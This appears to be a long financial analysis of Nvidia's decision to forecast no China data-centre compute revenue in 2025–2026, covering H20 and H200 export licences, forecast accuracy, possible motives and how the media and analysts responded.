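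For the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia forecast revenue of $45.0 billion, which it said reflected a loss of about $8.0 billion in H20 revenue because of the restriction. That loss is more than the $7.1 billion of H20s that Nvidia had sold or been ready to ship in the previous quarter, so the forecast evidently left out almost all H20 sales to China. But Nvidia did not yet say it was assuming zero. Kress told analysts to expect "a meaningful decrease" in data-centre revenue from China, a category that also includes networking equipment.

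On the same call, Huang said the restriction had "ended our Hopper Data Center business in China" because Nvidia could not weaken the Hopper design any further to comply. He valued the Chinese market at $50 billion and said it was effectively closed to US companies.

Two weeks later, on 12 June, Huang told CNN that he had informed investors that "going forward, our forecasts will not include the China market". He said a trade deal that let Nvidia sell there again would be "a great bonus". Taken literally, his statement went further than Nvidia's later outlooks, which never excluded more than data-centre compute.

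Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Rogelberg that Huang needed to forecast cautiously "given the China variable". US and Chinese officials had met in London that week to work out a trade framework, and some people already expected Washington to relax its controls. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, said the government had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls".

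Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China in the quarter to July 2025, but China still supplied a "low-single digit percentage" of its $41.1 billion data-centre revenue, with each percentage point worth about $410 million. Most of the revenue from China may have come from networking equipment, but Kress gave no breakdown. Sales of the H20, and later the H200, are therefore a better test of Nvidia's forecasts than its total data-centre revenue from China.

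Kress had said in May that the H20 had no market outside China. But Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer elsewhere that quarter, and so reversed $180 million of the write-down.

### The licences of summer 2025 and the 15%

Kress said on NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, that the US government began reviewing applications to sell H20s in late July 2025. A "select number" of Chinese customers had received licences over the previous few weeks, but Nvidia had not shipped them anything. Paoli (2025) wrote in *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations* that the government started issuing licences in July, but Nvidia's annual report gives the date as August, which fits Kress's account better.

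US officials had told Nvidia they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, and the Trump administration had announced similar plans for AMD's chips. At the time of the August call, the government had not published a regulation to bring this into effect, so the arrangement rested on officials' statements. The later 25% tariff on the H200 had a firmer legal basis.

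### August 2025: zero, or up to $5 billion?

Nvidia forecast revenue of $54 billion for the quarter to October 2025, plus or minus 2%. Kress said twice on the call that this included no H20 shipments to customers in China. She said Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s there during the quarter if geopolitical tensions eased, and more if it received more orders.

These sums were larger than the forecast's margin of error of $1.08 billion either way. Including the H20 estimate would have raised the forecast to between $56 billion and $59 billion. A year later, Kress gave no such estimate for the H200.

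Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked what had to happen for Nvidia to make the $2 billion to $5 billion of sales, and what pace it could sustain afterwards. Kress said customers were interested, and Nvidia had its first licences and had chips ready to ship. But it was still waiting on the two governments, and for companies to decide what to buy. "It's still open at this time," she said. She gave no figure for later quarters.

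Kress based the range of $2 billion to $5 billion on the licences and stock Nvidia had, and she spoke of interest from customers, not orders. So the range was closer to an estimate of what Nvidia could supply than a forecast of what Chinese companies would buy.

Huang sounded more confident on the same call. He said the government had approved "many licenses" and estimated that China would be a $50 billion opportunity that year if Nvidia could offer competitive products there. He expected that opportunity to grow by about 50% a year and hoped to get permission to sell Blackwell chips too. Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley congratulated the company on "reopening the China opportunity".

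Nvidia's shares fell 4% in after-hours trading. The headline of Paoli's article attributed the fall to the absence of H20 sales to China, but the article contains little evidence for that. Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group, speaking before the call, thought investors were probably reacting to "a so-so number". Revenue had beaten analysts' consensus by only about 0.5%.

### What happened to the H20 orders

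Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, Kress said on NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that November. That is one-fortieth of the low end of her August range. She said large purchase orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. There was still demand for Hopper chips elsewhere, as Nvidia's total Hopper revenue that quarter was about $2 billion, nearly all from chips other than the H20.

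The outlook for the next quarter was $65 billion. Kress said that, "consistent with last quarter", Nvidia was assuming no data-centre compute revenue from China, but the August assumption had covered only the H20. The change probably made little difference to the forecast, since Kress said Nvidia was unable to ship more competitive data-centre processors to China.

The November press release from NVIDIA (2025) gives the $65 billion forecast without mentioning China, so investors had to learn of the assumption elsewhere. In February 2026 NVIDIA stated the assumption in the release, directly after the revenue forecast. It used the same sentence in May and August.

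The closest precedent for August 2026 is November 2025, when Nvidia had just reported a small amount of revenue from licensed chips in China but still assumed none for the following quarter. That assumption was nearly right. Nvidia reported total revenue of about $60 million under the August 2025 licences in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2026. Subtracting the $50 million from the October quarter leaves roughly $10 million for the period after it, though both numbers are rounded.

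At 15%, the US government's share of that $60 million would have been $9 million. If Nvidia had sold the $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s, the government's share would have been $300 million to $750 million in a single quarter.

### H200 licences without revenue

Trump announced the H200 exports less than three weeks after the November call. By its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) on 25 February, Nvidia had a licence but no H200 revenue from China. It forecast revenue of $78 billion for the quarter to April, again with no data-centre compute revenue from China.

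Unlike in August 2025, Kress did not estimate how much Nvidia might sell if the obstacles went away. She warned that Chinese competitors, which had recently raised money on the stock market, were making progress and could change the structure of the global AI industry over the long term.

On NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) on 20 May, Kress said that Nvidia still had no revenue from the licensed H200s and was uncertain whether China would allow any imports. "As a result", she said, Nvidia was leaving Chinese data-centre compute out of its $91 billion outlook. By August, Nvidia had sold some H200s, so the first of these reasons no longer applied.

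That month, Huang told CNBC that Chinese chipmakers were "doing quite well, because we've evacuated that market", and predicted an extraordinary year for Huawei. Zafar, in *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*, took this to mean that Nvidia had conceded the market to local companies. Zafar also cited reports that government pressure explained some of Huawei's growth, and an estimate that even two million Huawei AI chips in 2026 would provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

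"Evacuated" was a fair description of Nvidia's market share in China, but the company had not given up on selling there. Two months earlier, it had restarted H200 production for Chinese customers. Huang also said it would be "delighted" to serve the Chinese market. A year before, he had declared the Hopper business in China over, but Nvidia had since sold H20s there. Within weeks or months of the CNBC interview, it was shipping H200s too. Kress's statements, which allowed for sales that Nvidia could not yet count on, have proved more accurate than Huang's.

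### How accurate was the zero?

Nvidia's revenue can be compared with its forecast in each of the five quarters. The middle columns use the midpoint of the forecast range.

| Quarter to | Revenue forecast | Actual revenue | Difference | H20 or H200 sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | $45.0 billion | $46.7 billion | $1.7 billion | No H20s |
| October 2025 | $54.0 billion | $57.0 billion | $3.0 billion | About $50 million |
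| January 2026 | $65.0 billion | $68.1 billion | $3.1 billion | Roughly $10 million |
| April 2026 | $78.0 billion | $81.6 billion | $3.6 billion | No H200s |
| July 2026 | $91.0 billion | $96.2 billion | $5.2 billion | Under $890 million |

Revenue exceeded the top of Nvidia's forecast range every time, mostly because sales outside China were higher than Nvidia expected. In the October 2025 quarter, H20 sales accounted for less than 2% of the $3.0 billion difference between revenue and the forecast. In the July 2026 quarter, for which NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion, H200 sales to China accounted for at most 17% of the difference.

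The zero was also a better forecast than the alternative Kress gave in August 2025, a range with a midpoint of $3.5 billion, about 70 times what Nvidia sold. Adding that midpoint to the outlook would have produced a more accurate total, $57.5 billion against actual revenue of $57.0 billion, but only because stronger sales elsewhere made up for the missing Chinese orders.

An assumption of zero sales can only be too low, so every error was an underestimate. The errors were at most 0.1% of revenue up to April 2026, but the error for the July 2026 quarter could be as large as 0.9%.

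The forecasts were also not independent tests, because Nvidia made the same assumption each time while the same two governments restricted or discouraged sales. One lasting obstacle could therefore make a forecast of zero appear accurate for several quarters. Their accuracy up to April 2026 is a weaker guide to what would happen once H200s could reach China. The July 2026 quarter was the first in which any did, and the forecast may have missed by more that quarter than in all the earlier quarters combined.

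## Why leave out sales that had already begun?

The only reason Nvidia gave in August for forecasting no data-centre chip revenue from China was "ongoing geopolitical uncertainty", which Kress cited without elaborating. Outsiders might infer other reasons from the company's figures and incentives, such as habitual caution, the small size of the sales, their low margins, a shortage of supply or Nvidia's interests in Washington. Kress mentioned margins just before she gave her reason, but did not connect them to the forecast.

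### Either government could stop a sale

Each H200 delivery needed a US licence and, by mid-August, the approval of China's economic planning agency. Both permissions had to stay in force until the chips had cleared US customs and the testing laboratory and reached the buyer. Nvidia published its forecast with 60 days of the third quarter left.

Suppose, for illustration, that each government had a 70% chance of allowing shipments until the end of the quarter. If the two decisions were independent, the chance that both would allow them would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The decisions probably weren't independent, because better relations could lead both governments to relax and a dispute could lead both to tighten. In that case, the chance would be between 49% and 70%.

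Even if Nvidia had known the odds, it would not have had an obvious number to forecast. If it had an even chance of getting both approvals, and expected $1 billion of sales with them and nothing without them, the average would be $500 million, which matches neither outcome.

In the risk factors of its 10-Q, Nvidia warned that the US government could change its export rules "at any time" and leave the company with chips it could not sell. Licences could be temporary, or come with conditions that customers could not or would not meet. Nvidia also said that the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of a defence bill, could let private parties overturn the administration's licensing decisions.

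Nvidia wrote that the Chinese government had discouraged customers from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-centre products, even those designed for China. A Chinese agency had also endorsed new efficiency standards for data-centre chips, and Nvidia warned that officials could apply them in a way that excluded its products.

Satisfying one government could also cause trouble with the other. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulator reached a preliminary finding against Nvidia over its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. US export rules had required Nvidia to sell weaker products in China, and the regulator considered these sales unfair to Chinese customers and a breach of the terms on which it had approved the purchase. Even a proposed US law could hurt sales. After American lawmakers proposed mandatory features for Nvidia's chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned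 whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which put customers off.

Companies have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so a warning in a 10-Q is weak evidence that the company expects the event. But several of these events had already happened. The US government restricted the H20 without a grace period in April 2025, and Chinese customs turned H200s away in January 2026.

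Later events also fit Kress's reason. In November she said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain why. Around 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's newly appointed chair, spoke of "national security dynamics" changing the company's market, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). These events don't prove what Nvidia's managers believed in August, but they do show that the risk the managers cited was real.

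Uncertainty alone does not explain why Nvidia chose zero. A company can forecast a reduced amount or give a separate range for the uncertain sales, as Kress did for the H20 in August 2025. That range proved far too high, which may have made her less willing to offer another.

### Missing a forecast costs more than beating one

Leaving out doubtful sales makes a forecast easier to meet. Suppose Nvidia expected $108.0 billion from the rest of its business and thought it might sell another $0.8 billion of H200s in China. The table compares the same results with a forecast that includes the China sales and one that leaves them out.

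| Forecast | If the China sales happen | If they fall through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $108.8 billion, with China | On target | $0.8 billion short |
| $108.0 billion, without China | $0.8 billion above | On target |

The forecast without China looks better in both cases on the day of the results. Its disadvantage is that investors see a lower number when Nvidia issues it. Nvidia's August 2025 outlook, which left out the H20, had a midpoint of $54 billion. It disappointed the market because some analysts had expected more than $56 billion, according to S&P Global.

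A year later, Nvidia didn't need sales in China to beat analysts' expectations. Analysts had expected a third-quarter forecast of about $105.4 billion (Kyal, 2026, *Nvidia postQ*), and even the bottom of Nvidia's range was higher, at $105.84 billion. Leaving out the H200 therefore did the company little harm on the day of the announcement.

Nvidia's record also suggests that it forecasts cautiously. According to Curdie (2026), in *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA:NASDAQ)*, second-quarter revenue was 5.7% above the midpoint of the company's forecast, and revenue had beaten the midpoint in each of the previous four quarters. Unbiased forecasts would sometimes be too high. But demand for AI chips was growing quickly throughout this period, and Nvidia could have kept underestimating that growth without meaning to be cautious.

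Huang came closest to describing Nvidia's approach when he discussed its fiscal 2028 forecast on the August call. He said demand was much greater than the forecast, but that Nvidia's supply "allows us to confidently deliver 70%" growth, according to Nvidia's transcript. By that standard, Nvidia forecasts only what it is confident of delivering, which may be less than its best guess. H200 sales in China would not have met that standard in August. But Huang was talking about supply, and neither he nor Kress applied the standard to China.

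A forecast without China may also be easier for analysts to use. They can add their own estimates of H200 sales and compare the outlook directly with the previous three, which excluded China too. If Nvidia had included any H200 sales, investors would have inferred that it expected Beijing to keep approving imports. Beijing might not have welcomed that, since it was trying to direct demand to Chinese chipmakers.

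### Were the sales too small to matter?

At their second-quarter level of under $0.89 billion, H200 sales would have been less than half of the forecast's $2.16 billion margin of error. Nvidia also seems to round its revenue forecasts. The midpoints of the last six, from $45 billion to $108 billion, were all whole billions, so the H200 sales would have been smaller than the $1 billion increments it appears to use.

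But if the sales were too small to matter, Nvidia could also have included them safely. If it had forecast $108.0 billion, with $0.89 billion from China, and then lost all of the China sales, revenue would have been $107.1 billion, well within the forecast range. The small size of the sales explains why leaving them out did little harm, but not why Nvidia left them out. It also weakens the argument that Nvidia was being cautious, because including sales this small carried little risk of missing the forecast.

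The second quarter was also a poor guide to the third, because shipments had begun partway through it and Nvidia had used only a fraction of its licences. AsiaOne reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in China in the third quarter, slightly more than the forecast's margin of error. Nobody outside the company could have predicted that from the August figures. But Nvidia had licences, stock and interested customers, so it must have known that sales could rise well above $0.89 billion. That potential for higher sales strengthens the case that Nvidia left China out of its forecast from caution.

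### Why did the shipments lower gross margin?

Kress called current Hopper shipments dilutive but did not say why. The 25% tariff is probably a large part of the reason. Nvidia does not publish prices or costs for the H200, so the ones in this example are hypothetical. A chip that sells for 100 and costs 25 to make has a margin of 75%, the same as Nvidia's average in the second quarter.

| | Without the tariff | With the tariff |
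| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of the chip | 25 | 25 |
| Tariff | 0 | 25 |
| Gross profit | 75 | 50 |
| Gross margin | 75% | 50% |

The gross margin depends on how Nvidia accounts for the payment. Nvidia's 10-Q includes tariffs in the cost of revenue, along with items such as chip manufacturing, memory and shipping, so the tariff reduces gross profit but not revenue, as in the table. If Nvidia instead deducted the payment from revenue, as a company might with a share of sales, revenue would be 75 and gross profit still 50, for a margin of 67%.

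The tariff applies to the value that Nvidia declares at customs, which may be lower than the price the customer pays. In general:

gross margin = 1 − (cost ÷ price) − 0.25 × (customs value ÷ price)

If the customs value equals the price, the tariff lowers the margin by 25 percentage points, leaving 75% minus the chip's cost as a share of its price. Even a chip that cost nothing to make would have a margin of only 75%. On those terms, every H200 that Nvidia sold in China lowered its average margin, and a higher price could not fully offset this. If Nvidia declared a value of 60 for the chip in the table, the tariff would be 15 and the margin 60%. Nvidia did not expect to pass any of the tariff on to customers in future.

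Nvidia's $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200s may have raised its margin on some of the chips it later shipped to China. A company that writes down stock records part of the cost early, so the stock looks more profitable if the company sells it later. Some of the shipped chips may have come from the written-down stock and so earned a margin above 50%. But across all products, sales of written-down stock and settlements of purchase commitments added back only $177 million in the second quarter, and Kress's word "dilutive" implies that the shipments as a whole still earned a lower margin than the company's average.

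Selling so few chips at a low margin hardly changes that average. Adding $890 million of H200 sales at a 50% margin to the third-quarter forecast would have lowered its margin from 74.0% to 73.8%, well within Nvidia's range of plus or minus half a point. Those sales would also have added $445 million to gross profit. With the $2.4 billion of H200s that Nvidia eventually sold, the forecast margin would have been about 73.5%, at the edge of the range.

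Nvidia had a reason to protect its margins that day. Kress said that memory prices had risen more than the company expected, and she forecast that gross margin would fall to between 71% and 72% in the fourth quarter and recover only to 72% or 73% in fiscal 2028. Kyal noted that the third-quarter forecast of 74.0% was already below what analysts had expected. Leaving out the H200 improved that forecast by 0.2 percentage points, a small gain compared with the expected fall of three or four points from memory costs. Kress also volunteered that the shipments reduced margins, which she did not need to do if she wanted to hide their effect.

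### Did Nvidia need its supply for other customers?

Nvidia was short of supply in August. Kress called the forecast of about 70% revenue growth in fiscal 2028 "supply-constrained" and expected supply to limit sales at least until the end of that year. Analysts had expected 44%, according to Kyal. Customers' own forecasts pointed to about 100%.

If fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third-quarter forecast, Nvidia would take in about $394 billion in fiscal 2027. The gap between 70% and 100% of that is about $118 billion, more than 130 times the H200 sales of the second quarter. A company with that much unmet demand has little reason to pursue small, low-margin orders that two governments can block.

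New H200s would need wafers, packaging and memory, as would Nvidia's newer products. Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Huang to rank shortages such as memory, chip manufacturing and data-centre power. Huang did not rank them or mention Hopper, but said "our entire supply chain is challenged". The best evidence that the H200 competes directly with newer products for supplies is the March report that Nvidia had moved H200 capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin. But the reported reason was the deadlock over approvals, and Nvidia soon restarted H200 production.

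US licence terms could make a shortage worse for Chinese buyers, because Nvidia has to certify that its H200 exports will not delay supply to US customers. That becomes harder to certify for newly made chips as supply tightens.

But Nvidia already had H200s to sell, about 500,000 by the Financial Times's estimate, and shipping finished chips takes no new wafers or memory. Nvidia could have a surplus of H200s and a shortage of Vera Rubin systems at the same time because customers were also short of data-centre space and power, and newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Limited supply could have reduced H200 sales in later quarters, but it does not explain a forecast of none for the 60 days after 26 August.

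### Did the zero help Nvidia in Washington?

Forecasting no revenue in every outlook also gives Nvidia a simple number to use in its argument against export controls. The company wrote in its 10-Q that being shut out of China had helped competitors build larger groups of customers and developers, which they could use to challenge it worldwide. AsiaOne reported that the US government had relaxed its policy on the H200 after months of lobbying by Huang, so Nvidia had an interest in how officials saw its position in China.

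Nvidia describes the obstacle differently in two parts of its 10-Q. In the passage on the H200 licences, it wrote that the Chinese government had restricted sales. In a later passage on Chinese efficiency standards, it described itself as "effectively foreclosed from the China market by U.S. export controls". The second description is more useful to a company lobbying Washington. Both can be true, because US rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China while Beijing restricted the older ones that Washington allowed.

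Nvidia's press release probably left out the shipments because they were under 1% of data-centre revenue and the company disclosed them in three other places the same day. This is a simpler explanation than selective disclosure, although mentioning only the forecast of zero revenue from China might look selective.

It is also unclear whether a forecast of zero would persuade anyone. An opponent of chip exports could argue that Nvidia did not need the sales, since it was forecasting $108 billion without China. Nvidia had a motive, but there is no direct evidence that it affected the forecast, and none of the company's August statements connects the outlook to its lobbying.

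### Which explanation has the most evidence?

Comparing the August 2026 forecast with the one from August 2025 helps separate the explanations. The H20 sales that Nvidia left out in 2025 could have been several times that forecast's margin of error, so small size cannot explain the omission. Margins and supply are also weaker explanations for 2025, because the planned 15% payment was a lower rate than the later tariff and Nvidia had H20s ready to ship. In both years, Nvidia needed two governments' consent and could not count on getting it.

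The evidence therefore best supports the reason Kress gave, which was uncertainty. It fits both forecasts, the risks Nvidia described in its filings and the later halt in shipments. Caution is the second-best explanation and complements hers, because a cautious forecaster leaves out uncertain sales. Nvidia's record of beating its forecasts and Huang's remark about what the company could "confidently deliver" support it, though only indirectly.

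The small size of the second-quarter sales ranks third because it made them easy to leave out. Margins rank fourth. Kress confirmed that the shipments lowered margins, but the effect was too small to drive the forecast. Supply ranks below margins because Nvidia had a large stock of finished H200s, even though newer products were in severe shortage. The Washington explanation ranks last because the only evidence for it is a motive.

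## How did the press, analysts and investors read the forecast?

Most coverage of Nvidia's August results focused on its forecast of about 70% revenue growth in fiscal 2028. Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026) summarised the results with that forecast and a warning about memory shortages. Few writers interpreted the forecast of no data-centre compute revenue from China, and the writer who drew the most from it was discussing Europe.

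### TNW's argument about leverage

On 28 August the European technology news site TNW (The Next Web) argued that the H200 story was "really about leverage". Nvidia had left China, the world's second-largest economy, out of its forecast and still expected to grow, so it could do without even a very large market. Europe was in a much weaker position. The European Union wants up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models, but had committed little public money to them and would have to fill them with chips that Europe does not make.

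TNW thought timing was also a problem for the buyers, because Nvidia's server prices would rise by more than 15% from early 2027 and the first gigafactories would not open until mid-2028. It had argued before that renting American chips from a European address gives only an illusion of independence.

TNW's headline wrongly applies the forecast of zero revenue from China to chips that Nvidia had already sold. The article also puts the forecast rise in Nvidia's revenue at "roughly a fifth", but it is 12%. TNW may have compared the forecast for the whole company with data-centre revenue alone, which would give 21%. Neither mistake weakens the argument much, since 12% in three months is still fast growth.

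TNW put the EU's firm commitment to the gigafactories at about €1 billion, or roughly a day of Nvidia's data-centre sales. This comparison is more accurate. Those sales averaged $978 million a day, and €1 billion is about $1.13 billion at the exchange rate used by the German broadcaster DW (2026), or 28 hours of sales.

### How much money do the gigafactories have?

The EU opened bidding for the gigafactories on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November. DW and the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) give the same budget as TNW, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors.

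CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* lists the amounts for each site, which show where the €1 billion comes from. These amounts are maximums and cover only the EU's own contribution.

| | Phase one | Phase two | Both phases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four medium-sized sites | €0.4 billion | €1.6 billion | €2.0 billion |
| Three large sites | €0.6 billion | €2.4 billion | €3.0 billion |
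| All seven | €1.0 billion | €4.0 billion | €5.0 billion |

Member states are supposed to match the EU's money, which brings the public total to €10 billion. Only the first €1 billion from the EU is firm, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Most of the public money has to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which member states have yet to agree on. EuroHPC JU, the European body running the competition, confirms that the funding depends on that budget in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

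TNW was therefore right that most of the public money is uncertain, but its comparison makes the project look smaller than it is. If member states match the first €1 billion, the public commitment equals a little over two days of Nvidia's data-centre sales, while the full €30 billion would equal about 35 days. The EU and member states will spend the public share on computing time at the finished sites, not on construction, and expect that guaranteed demand to attract the private investors who pay for most of the project.

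TNW wrote that each site would house at least 100,000 chips, but Open Future gives that minimum only for the three large sites. Its minimum for the other four is 75,000, which makes at least 600,000 in all. These numbers appear to be targets for the second phase. CDE Almería puts the second-phase minimum for a medium-sized site at three times the number of advanced processors in Europe's most powerful existing AI facility, and for a large site at four times. Both multiples match Open Future's figures if that facility has about 25,000. Reaching those figures would then depend on the phase for which the EU has not yet secured its money.

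The chips may not all come from Nvidia, although TNW assumed they would. The winning bidders can buy from any supplier in Europe or in "likeminded countries", and may reserve some of their purchases for European start-ups. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia. Nvidia will probably still win a large share.

TNW's timetable is plausible. EuroHPC JU plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and they have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to start operating. A winner that signed in March 2027 would have until September 2028. The price rise is less certain. On NVIDIA's call, Kress said price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which begins in February 2027, but gave no percentage. In *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* (2026), the research and advisory firm Futurum put the increases above 15% only "in some cases".

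### Does the forecast show that Nvidia has leverage?

Nvidia's forecast for China is weak evidence of its power over customers. A seller with leverage can turn a buyer away and wait for better terms. Nvidia had been trying to sell H200s in China, but the US and Chinese governments obstructed the sales. Nvidia also could not get its Chinese customers to pay part of the 25% tariff, although it was raising prices elsewhere.

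The 12% growth forecast is also weak evidence of Nvidia's ability to do without China, because the company had less than $890 million of quarterly H200 sales there to lose. Nvidia had also left Chinese data-centre compute out of its previous three outlooks. Its growth over a longer period is better evidence for TNW's point. The H20 made up about 12% of data-centre revenue in the quarter when the US government restricted it in April 2025. Nvidia then sold almost no H20s in China, and its total revenue still more than doubled in the year to July 2026.

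Nvidia's leverage over European buyers comes from the shortage of its newer chips, so TNW's argument about Europe does not depend on China. If a European buyer hesitates, another customer will take its place. On the August call, Kress announced that Amazon's cloud business would install another two million Nvidia GPUs over about two years. All seven gigafactories together would need at least 600,000 chips, and that minimum is less than a third of Amazon's order.

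This leverage has limits. Large technology companies are spending a growing share of their budgets on designing their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates, shares rise* (2026), and Meta planned to start manufacturing one in September. A gigafactory consortium is unlikely to be able to design its own chips, though it could buy from AMD. Nvidia therefore probably has more leverage over Europe's new buyers than over its biggest American customers.

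### A cleaner forecast, or a possible bonus?

Futurum took a more practical view. Leaving out China, it wrote on 31 August, gave "a cleaner indication of underlying demand elsewhere".

Second-quarter revenue included H200s sold in China and the third-quarter forecast included none, so a direct comparison slightly understates growth elsewhere. If Nvidia had sold the full $890 million of H200s there, second-quarter revenue without them would have been $95.3 billion, and the forecast growth would be 13.3% instead of 12.2%. Both growth rates could still reflect other sales in China, because the forecast could include gaming chips and networking equipment sold there.

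Futurum also concluded that Nvidia's performance with its other customers would "carry greater weight" because the outlook assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China. The figures give little support for this, since those customers already provided nearly all of Nvidia's revenue and would have done so even if H200 sales in China had continued at the second-quarter rate. Futurum disclosed that it had used AI to help produce the article and that it works for many technology companies, including some mentioned in it.

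Investors could also treat Chinese sales as a possible bonus on top of the forecast, as Huang had suggested in June 2025. The size of that bonus was uncertain. At the second-quarter rate, H200 sales would have added less than 1% to the $108.0 billion forecast. By one estimate, the US government had approved $10 billion of H200 sales, and completing them all in one quarter would have added about 9%.

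AsiaOne called the China business "highly uncertain" and recounted the months of stalled deliveries, but did not estimate what it might be worth. It also reported that Nvidia had begun offering its Vera CPU to Chinese clients in June, for delivery as early as August. Vera gave Nvidia a possible source of Chinese revenue beyond the H200.

A possible bonus from China does not contradict TNW's argument, since a company can manage without a market and still want to sell there.

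### How Chinese outlets described the H200's return

Chinese reports gave more attention to how few H200s had arrived. On 27 August, the business news outlet Caixin reported in *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026) that the H200 had returned to China but made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Caixin calculated that this was at most about $900 million, or 6.05 billion yuan, and described deliveries as very limited in number, citing Kessler's testimony in July.

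Caixin was more careful than TNW about the timing. It wrote that Nvidia was "still" not assuming revenue from China in its next forecast, so readers could tell the practice was not new. It also noted that Kress had given a figure for China for the first time in several quarters. But it described the excluded revenue as coming from Chinese data centres in general, without distinguishing compute from networking equipment.

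The technology site 快科技 kept that distinction. Its headline presented the figure of less than 1% as a frank admission by Nvidia. The article contrasted the US allowance for each company with the much smaller deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, and said supply remained strictly limited. Readers could infer that the US government was not the main obstacle, but the article did not say who was limiting supply or mention that Beijing had restricted purchases.

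Neither outlet called the return token, though their figures would support the description. In January, ByteDance had reportedly been ready to order more than 200,000 H200s, about 20 times what it had received by August. But "token" would have been premature as a forecast, because licensed sales rose to a reported $2.4 billion in the third quarter before Nvidia said it would ship no more, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

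### What moved the share price?

Nvidia's shares at first fell slightly after the results came out on 26 August, according to a picture caption in *Nvidia übertrifft mit Umsatzprognose Erwartungen* (2026), a report from the Austrian news agency APA. They then rose by more than 4% in after-hours trading, AsiaOne reported.

The order of events suggests that the forecast of 70% growth caused the rally. The press release already contained the $108.0 billion forecast and the assumption about China, and Kress announced the 70% figure later, on the call. In *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, Gerut (2026) credited her comments with the rally. Melissa Otto, who leads research at Visible Alpha, S&P Global's service for compiling analysts' estimates, agreed: "I think what wowed the market was that 70%".

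The third-quarter forecast was a smaller surprise. It beat the average of analysts' published estimates, which the data company LSEG put at $104.19 billion. But professional investors often expect more than analysts publish, and Gerut put these informal expectations at $105 billion to $108 billion. Nvidia's forecast only reached the top of that range. The 70% forecast for fiscal 2028 implied over $100 billion more revenue than analysts had been expecting. By comparison, a full year of H200 sales in China at the second-quarter rate would have come to less than $3.6 billion.

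The early dip is harder to explain, and AsiaOne gave no reason for it. The China assumption is an unlikely cause because investors had already seen it in February and May. A more plausible reason for a small fall is the release's gross margin forecast of 74%, which was below the 74.77% that analysts expected.

Nvidia's shares closed up 8.74% on 27 August, a gain of about $450 billion on a market value of $5.16 trillion. AP's *Tech stocks lead Wall Street* (2026) attributed the rise to higher profits than expected and, above all, to the growth forecasts. *U.S. stocks climb after strong Nvidia earnings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gave much the same explanation. Neither article mentioned Nvidia's sales in China.

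Other news may have contributed to the rise. Salesforce's shares rose 22.6% the same day after it reported strong results, and technology was the only one of the 11 sectors in the S&P 500 share index to gain. Xinhua also mentioned reports that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, for $12.9 billion. The rise therefore can't be attributed entirely to the growth forecast, and it doesn't show what investors thought about China.

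A year earlier, the shares had fallen after Nvidia left the H20 out of its outlook. Nellis, Cherney and Bajwa of Reuters linked the fall to uncertainty about China, but also noted that data-centre results had disappointed some analysts. Investors had more reason to care about China then, because Kress thought Nvidia might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s, equal to 4% to 9% of its $54 billion forecast. The forecast also beat LSEG's average estimate by only 1.6%, compared with 3.7% in August 2026.

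### Why did no analyst ask about China?

Eight analysts asked questions on Nvidia's August call, and none raised China. Three, from Morgan Stanley, Bernstein and Goldman Sachs, asked about the 70% growth forecast or the shortages limiting that growth. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked how AI systems that improve themselves would affect demand. The other four asked about Nvidia's share of the inference market, its financial commitments, open AI models and its revenue per gigawatt.

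Two of the eight, Vivek Arya of Bank of America and Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley, had brought up China on the August 2025 call. This time Moore asked about the 70%. Arya asked about roughly $500 billion of commitments and guarantees, and about customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic that were designing their own chips.

The change suggests that analysts had come to see China as less urgent than these subjects. They had good reason to, because Nvidia had just disclosed up to $108.5 billion of exposure to guarantees, according to Gerut, more than 120 times the upper limit for its H200 sales in China. Having to pay out on one of the large guarantees could cost Nvidia far more than losing its licensed business in China.

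Analysts may have thought China important and still not asked about it on the call. A caller who gets one turn is likely to ask about the newest and largest numbers. Kress had already given a reason for the zero, and an analyst might have expected Huang to add little about decisions that rested with two governments. Analysts can also question a company after a call or cover a subject in their written research. Kyal, writing for Visible Alpha on 4 September, included the China assumption in a summary of the forecast but did not comment on it.

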